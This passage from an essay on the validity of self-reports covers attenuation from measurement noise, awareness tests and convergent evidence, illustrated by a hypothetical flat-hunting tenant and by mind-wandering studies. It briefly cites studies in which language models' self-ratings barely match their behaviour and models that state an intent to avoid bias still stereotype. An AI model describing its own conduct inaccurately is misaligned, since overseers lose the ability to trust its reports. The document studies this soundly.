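When one of these predictions fails, the fault could lie in the rating, the measure of behaviour or the theory that connects them, and the failed correlation doesn't show which. Rakow made this complaint about researchers who treated fitted weights as the truth. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a psychiatrist who rates a patient as rigid partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter. A psychologist who judges a test by its agreement with that rating is relying partly on the blotter incident. People can also come to trust a good measure more than the criterion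 they first checked it against. They first trusted thermometers because the readings agreed with how hot things felt, and now they trust the thermometer over the feeling.

More researchers endorse this advice than follow it. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack complains that few researchers use such networks to quantify validity, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

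In Samuel Messick's 1989 account, which came to dominate the field, validity is a property of how someone interprets and uses a score, and the user has to justify that use with an argument. A tenant's rating of 8 for the commute may be good enough for a letting agent deciding which flats to show her next. The agent only needs people who say 8 to like flats near their work, however they arrived at the number. His success with the rating doesn't justify using it to explain why the tenant took her last flat, so a researcher who wants to know that needs a different argument.

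Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, in *The concept of validity* (2004), proposed the simpler criterion that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the score. If the tenant would have said "the commute" whatever the reason for her choice, her answer might still be good enough for the agent, but by this criterion it would not measure her reason.

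This definition comes close to requiring grounding, but it also allows less direct causal routes. If the tenant infers her preference from her shortlist, her report can be valid because the preference caused the shortlist, which caused the report. Her friend's opinion could also be valid if the friend had seen the shortlist. Validity doesn't require privileged access, just as a thermometer can measure the temperature of soup without it. Attribution patching, which Atkinson and colleagues used on models' choices and reports, tests for a closer connection than this definition requires.

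One weakness of the causal account is that it sets no minimum for how strongly the attribute must affect the answer. A rating that moves slightly with the commute's real importance and a great deal with the tenant's mood would meet the definition, so researchers still need to know how large each influence is. The account also requires the attribute to exist. A tenant who takes whichever flat is better on more attributes has no separate weight for the commute, so no answer can measure one. This requirement seems to me a merit, since the fault in such a case lies with the question, but a researcher must then know something about how people choose before she can measure their reasons. The difficulty of establishing causes is likely to make validation hard but doesn't show that the definition is wrong, although some theorists would rather keep causes out of it for that reason.

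Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden also describe a more serious limit in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*. They argue that when a measurement model describes differences between people, a causal reading of it doesn't carry over to the individual. Tenants who care more about commuting may well rate it higher, but a tenant who starts working from home and stops caring about it may go on saying 8 out of habit. A researcher has to follow her through the change to find out whether her rating changes too. Guo and colleagues did something similar with a language model when they altered its behaviour and checked whether its explanations changed to match.

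### When noise looks like ignorance

If a tenant rates the commute 8 today and 6 tomorrow without changing her mind, her ratings contain random error. Reliability is the share of variation in a measure that is not random error. If tenants' ratings have a reliability of .70, 70% of the variation reflects stable differences between tenants and the rest is random error. Researchers can estimate reliability by asking the same people twice, or by checking whether two halves of a questionnaire agree.

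Random errors in two measures don't tend to rise and fall together, so they add nothing to what the measures share. They do make each measure more spread out, and a correlation divides what is shared by the spread. Noise therefore pulls correlations towards zero, which psychologists call attenuation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2)

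Suppose a researcher compares how much tenants say the commute matters with how much it affects their choices, and the true correlation is .80. If she estimates the effect on choices from a few dozen decisions, with a reliability of .60, and the ratings have a reliability of .70, she will observe about

.80 × √(.60 × .70) = .80 × .648 = .52

Even perfect self-knowledge would have given her only .65, so her result doesn't show that tenants know themselves only moderately well. Noise like this may partly explain the poor agreement in Farber's study of food choices.

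She can also reverse the formula, dividing .52 by .648 to recover .80. This works only if her reliability estimates are right. If she wrongly put them at .40 and .50, she would get a "true" correlation of 1.16, which is impossible. The correction also assumes that the errors are independent. If tenants are in a generous mood when they answer two questionnaires on the same afternoon, their errors will be correlated, and the observed correlation may be too high. Even a sound correction applies only to the group and doesn't make any one tenant's rating more trustworthy.

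Researchers have mistaken measurement noise for a lack of self-knowledge before. The Implicit Association Test infers people's automatic associations, such as between a social group and unpleasant words, from how quickly they sort items into categories. Early studies found almost no relation between these scores and the attitudes people reported, and researchers concluded that the test revealed attitudes people didn't know they had. Uhlmann points out in *The Problem of the Null in the Verification of Unconscious Cognition* that later studies found robust correlations after correcting for random error. Researchers also found a closer match when they asked people for their gut feelings instead of their considered opinions, so the early mismatch was partly due to asking the wrong question.

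A noisy test can also make people look unaware when the researcher sorts them by their scores. Suppose an experimenter flashes words too briefly to read comfortably, then gives each participant 20 two-way questions about what appeared. Everyone saw enough to be right 60% of the time in the long run, but by chance about a quarter of them will get ten or fewer right. If the experimenter keeps only those people, calls them unaware and finds that the words affected them, the result is not evidence of unconscious influence, because they did see a little. Shanks and Newell, in *The Primacy of Conscious Decision Making*, make this criticism of a 2012 study that claimed people can read and do arithmetic unconsciously. Researchers can make the same mistake by dropping the participants who mention a cue and studying the rest.

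High reliability doesn't make a measure valid. A tenant who says "the commute" every time about every flat is perfectly consistent, even if the commute had no effect on the choices. In Contreras's study of 25 language models, the self-ratings were highly reliable but correlated only .09 with people's ratings of the models' behaviour. Even if half the variation in the human ratings were noise, correcting for it would raise the correlation only to about .13.

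### When shared assumptions look like insight

Agreement between reports and behaviour can also make the reports look like better evidence than they are. Here are hypothetical weights for a tenant and a neighbour she has never met.

| Attribute | Tenant's stated weight | Tenant's fitted weight | Neighbour's fitted weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commute | 8 | 9 | 6 |
| Kitchen | 6 | 3 | 8 |
| Size | 5 | 5 | 5 |
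| Colour of the front door | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The tenant's stated weights correlate .86 with her own fitted weights and .85 with her neighbour's, so the high correlation with her own is little evidence of self-knowledge. Most of the agreement comes from everyone caring about the commute and hardly anyone caring about the door. On the kitchen, where the two women differ most, the tenant's stated weight is closer to her neighbour's fitted weight than to her own.

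A simple check is to pair each person's report with a stranger's choices and see how far the correlation falls. Plunkett and colleagues went further by training random preferences into their models, so the models couldn't guess them from common sense. An observer control serves a similar purpose, but it will overstate how much insight self-reports show if the observers lack some common knowledge.

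### Tests of awareness and their critics

A researcher should make sure she has asked properly before deciding that someone doesn't know why they did something. Newell and Shanks set out four criteria for a good test of awareness. One is reliability, which they use in an unusual sense, closer to freedom from bias than to freedom from random error.

| Criterion | What it requires | How a study can fall short |
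|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Things that don't affect the behaviour shouldn't affect the answer | Shoppers deny an effect of position to avoid looking silly |
| Relevance | The question covers the information that people actually used | The researcher asks about position when shoppers compared quality |
| Immediacy | The question comes during the behaviour, or as soon as possible afterwards | Russo's students forgot how they had solved a puzzle within seconds |
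| Sensitivity | People have the same cues when they answer as when they acted | The students had only their answer in front of them, without the puzzle |

The criteria can conflict. Asking during a task reduces forgetting but may change the task, as Newell and Shanks acknowledge. Giving people the original cues again may help them remember their reasoning, but it also helps them reconstruct it, as Russo's students may have done when they could see their sum again.

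The relevance requirement causes the most trouble. Newell and Shanks distinguish the information that triggers a decision from the earlier events that led the person to have that information. Suppose your mother told you as a child that spinach is full of iron, and you now order it because you believe it is healthy. You have forgotten what she said, but you can report the belief that led you to order it, so Newell and Shanks see no unconscious influence. They apply the same reasoning to the stockings. In their view, saying that position unconsciously influenced the choice is like saying that someone who takes the flat she saw on Thursday, after seeing others earlier in the week, was unconsciously influenced by the day.

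The tenant who took the last of six flats may also be aware of everything that Newell and Shanks require, if she can report how the flats compared in her mind. Yet she might have chosen another flat if she had seen them in a different order, and her report wouldn't reveal this. So a question about order may be the right one for finding out what would have changed her choice, even if it is irrelevant to whether she was conscious of her reasons. Judging relevance is also somewhat circular, because a researcher can't tell which information is relevant to a decision until she knows something about its causes.

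Newell and Shanks conclude from their review that there is little convincing evidence of unconscious influences on decisions. Uhlmann agrees that better questions sometimes reveal more awareness, but objects to the argument's implications. In most of this research, unawareness is a null result, meaning that researchers looked for awareness and found none. Such a result is convincing only if the measure would have detected any awareness that existed, and a sceptic can always say, even after seeing the data, that the question wasn't relevant enough or wasn't asked soon enough.

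A larger sample doesn't solve this. None of the 52 shoppers mentioned position without prompting, so the true share who would mention it is probably below about 6%. But we can't infer from that figure how many shoppers had noticed something they didn't think worth mentioning.

Uhlmann thinks researchers who call an influence conscious should bear the same burden of proof as those who call it unconscious. A lenient standard would require people's reported awareness to be statistically related to the effect, while a strict one would require the effect to appear only in people who report being aware of it. He also thinks some evidence of unconscious influence doesn't depend on null results. For example, people who analyse their reasons often report different attitudes afterwards, which he takes to mean that they didn't know their real reasons.

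Shanks and Newell reply that people could have been aware of their reasons both times, and that the analysis may simply have given them new ones. The jam experiments don't rule this out. Shanks and Newell also reject the view that researchers should treat every decision as unconscious until someone proves otherwise. A person presses a switch because she believes it will turn on the light, and if you tell her that you have disconnected it, she stops pressing. By the usual standards, her reportable belief caused the behaviour. But she doesn't have to work out afterwards which of several beliefs caused it, which is the hard part of explaining a choice of flat.

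Shanks and Newell concede this difficulty when they answer another pair of critics. People may decide first and construct the knowledge they report afterwards, and even a report made at the time may describe knowledge that played no part in the decision. This is the same problem as grounding. Shanks and Newell suggest checking whether reports predict choices better than bodily reactions do. In the Iowa Gambling Task, people draw cards from several decks, some of which lose money in the long run, and researchers measure how much they sweat before each draw. If what people say about the decks predicts their draws better than their sweating does, conscious knowledge becomes the more plausible cause. But the comparison is fair only if both measures are about equally reliable, because noise in a skin sensor could weaken the correlation between sweating and draws, an effect called attenuation.

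The two sides agree more than their titles suggest. Shanks and Newell expect that researchers will eventually establish unconscious influences under some conditions. They say one set of findings is already impressive evidence. In those studies, people who can state a rule for sorting items show strikingly different patterns of behaviour from people who can't.

### Convergent and discriminant evidence

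In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring several attributes, each by several methods. Measures of the same attribute should agree even when the methods differ, which gives convergent evidence. Measures of different attributes should agree less, even when the method is the same, which gives discriminant evidence. Suppose tenants' ratings of the commute correlate .50 with its influence on their choices, but .60 with their ratings of the kitchen. The second correlation weakens the evidence from the first, because some tenants may just give high numbers to everything.

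Kane, Smeekens and colleagues (2021), in *Testing the construct validity of competing measurement approaches to probed mind-wandering reports*, carried out an unusually thorough check of this kind. Psychologists study mind-wandering by interrupting people during a task and asking what they were just thinking. Kane and colleagues compared three versions of the question in groups of more than 260 students each:

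- "What" probes asked about the content of the thought, such as the task, a personal worry or a daydream.
- "Why" probes asked whether the student was thinking about the task, had drifted off on purpose, or had drifted off unintentionally.
- "How much" probes asked for a rating from 1, completely on-task, to 5, completely off-task.

The "why" version is the closest to a causal report. Kane and colleagues were suspicious of it for that reason, following Nisbett and Wilson's distinction between content and process.

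In one task, students pressed a key when they saw the name of an animal and held back when they saw a vegetable. Vegetables were rare, so students often pressed by mistake, and the probes came right after some of those trials. In the other task, students reported which way an arrow pointed while ignoring the symbols around it. How often a student's mind wandered in one task correlated .61 to .65 with how often it wandered in the other, whichever probe the student had. By this measure, the "why" reports were as consistent across tasks as the other reports.

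Reaction times gave some convergent evidence. They varied slightly more before students reported being off-task than before they reported being on-task. The difference averaged only 12 to 16 milliseconds, too small for the students to have noticed and used as a clue, so the reports must have reflected a real difference in their attention.

Mistakes told a different story, because students could easily tell when they had pressed for a vegetable.

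| Probe | Correct on the vegetable trial before an on-task report | Correct before an off-task report | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| What | 59.9% | 48.8% | 11 points |
| Why | 69.6% | 42.4% | 27 points |
| How much | 67.7% | 39.2% | 29 points |

If the "why" and "how much" probes were simply better at detecting mind-wandering, they should also have shown a larger difference in the timing that students couldn't notice, but they didn't show a clear one. Kane and colleagues suspect that students answering these probes partly reasoned backwards: "I got that wrong, so I must have drifted off". Bem's self-perception theory describes this kind of inference, here made within a second or two of the event. The argument is firmer for "why" than for "how much", because the timing difference was 7 milliseconds larger with "how much" probes than with "what" probes. That would pass the usual test of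 significance, though it missed the stricter threshold Kane and colleagues adopted.

"What" reports also correlated more strongly with tests of attention control (−.32 in the first task and −.22 in the second) than "why" reports did (−.16 and −.04). "Why" reports tended to correlate more strongly with how distractible students said they were in general. We would expect this pattern if people answer "why" from a theory about themselves. But these differences also missed the strict threshold, and Kane and colleagues leave them for a larger study to check.

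Discriminant evidence was weakest for the "why" probe's distinction between deliberate and accidental mind-wandering. The share of a student's off-task thoughts that were deliberate had almost no relation to attention control, self-described distractibility or a questionnaire about mind-wandering during the task. This doesn't prove the reports wrong, because correlations with other measures can test a report only when theory predicts what they should be. Kane and colleagues admit that theories of mind-wandering are too vague to predict how deliberate and accidental episodes should differ, and they wonder whether the opposite findings would have made anyone more or less confident.

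Questionnaires about the past did worse than the probes. When students looked back straight after a task, their answers correlated only about .37 with their reports during it. Even if both measures had a reliability of just .63, correcting for noise would raise the correlation to about .59, so the two were probably measuring partly different things. Three questionnaires about mind-wandering in general correlated .58 to .67 with one another but only .11 to .21 with the probes. The questionnaires agreed mostly with measures that shared their method, the problem Campbell and Fiske warned about.

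Researchers have begun to run similar checks on language models. Contreras compared self-ratings with human ratings and found little convergent evidence. Han and colleagues' study bears on the causal account, because telling models to be agreeable changed their self-ratings but had little effect on the behaviour the ratings were supposed to reflect. Young scored the same chains of thought in three ways and found that the grader can also add error.

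### What a report adds to an observer's prediction

An accurate report can still add nothing to what we already know. A measure's incremental validity is how much it improves the predictions we could make without it. Kane and colleagues tested their five-point ratings for this and found that the extra detail added nothing when comparing students. Average ratings predicted other measures no better than a simple count of on-task and off-task reports did.

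For causal reports, the natural comparison is with an observer. Suppose an observer predicts how strongly a longer commute would put each tenant off, and the tenants predict it themselves. If the observer's predictions correlate *a* with the truth, the tenants' correlate *b*, and the two sets correlate *c* with each other, then the best combination of them explains this share of the variation between tenants:

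share explained = (a² + b² − 2abc) / (1 − c²)

Let *a* and *b* both be .50, so that the observer alone explains 25%. If tenants and observer rely on the same common sense, their predictions might correlate .80, and adding the tenants' reports raises the total only to 28%. If their predictions correlate .20, the total rises to 42%. The reports are equally accurate in both cases, but in the second they contain much more information that the observer didn't have.

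So a self-report that is only as accurate as an observer's prediction may still be worth collecting, although Nisbett and Wilson would have counted it as no evidence of awareness. But if the observer's predictions are noisy, a second opinion will improve them even if it comes from someone with no inside knowledge, much as averaging two imprecise thermometers beats using one. To claim privileged access, a researcher would have to show that the tenant's report adds more than a second observer's would.

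In Levine and colleagues' election study, students' forecasts explained about 79% of the variation in their later feelings about the result, compared with about 55% for an outsider who knew only whom they supported. The gain is substantial, but some of it may reflect how each student uses a rating scale, because the outcome was another self-report from the same students.

A self-report can improve predictions even when it indicates something other than its literal meaning. A researcher who knew Kocielnik and colleagues' results could predict stereotyping quite well from models' stated intentions to avoid bias, if she took those intentions as a sign that the models would stereotype. The reports would be useful evidence, but nobody should take them as a description of how the models choose their answers.

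The table applies these requirements to Morris and colleagues' study of choices between homes and to Atkinson and colleagues' study of a model with randomly assigned preferences.

| Requirement | People choosing homes (Morris) | Model choosing for characters (Atkinson) |
|---|---|---|
| Low noise in the measure of behaviour | A hundred choices each; the method recovered simulated weights almost perfectly | Fitted weights correlated .92 with the assigned ones in the later copy |
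| Relevant, timely questions | Asked about the same nine attributes soon after the last choice | Asked for the weights directly, without a chain of thought |
| Agreement between report and behaviour | .80 and .86 | .83 in the later copy, .25 in the early one |
| Protection against shared assumptions | Observers saw the same choices and averaged .17 lower | Random weights made common sense useless |
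| Gain over an observer | Likely over human observers, less clear over a computer that fits the weights | Little over a computer that fits the weights |
| Evidence that the attribute caused the report | Indirect; past experience could explain both | Choices and reports relied on more of the same parts in accurate reporters |

Both studies asked about weights that a computer can estimate from behaviour, because otherwise nobody could have scored the reports. The reports therefore add little in the cases where researchers can check them. A self-report is most useful when someone has made too few choices for a computer to estimate the weights, as with a person who has rented one flat. A researcher who relies on a self-report there is assuming that people who can report their weights after a hundred choices from a table can also report what influenced a single choice that mattered, and she needs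 separate evidence for that.
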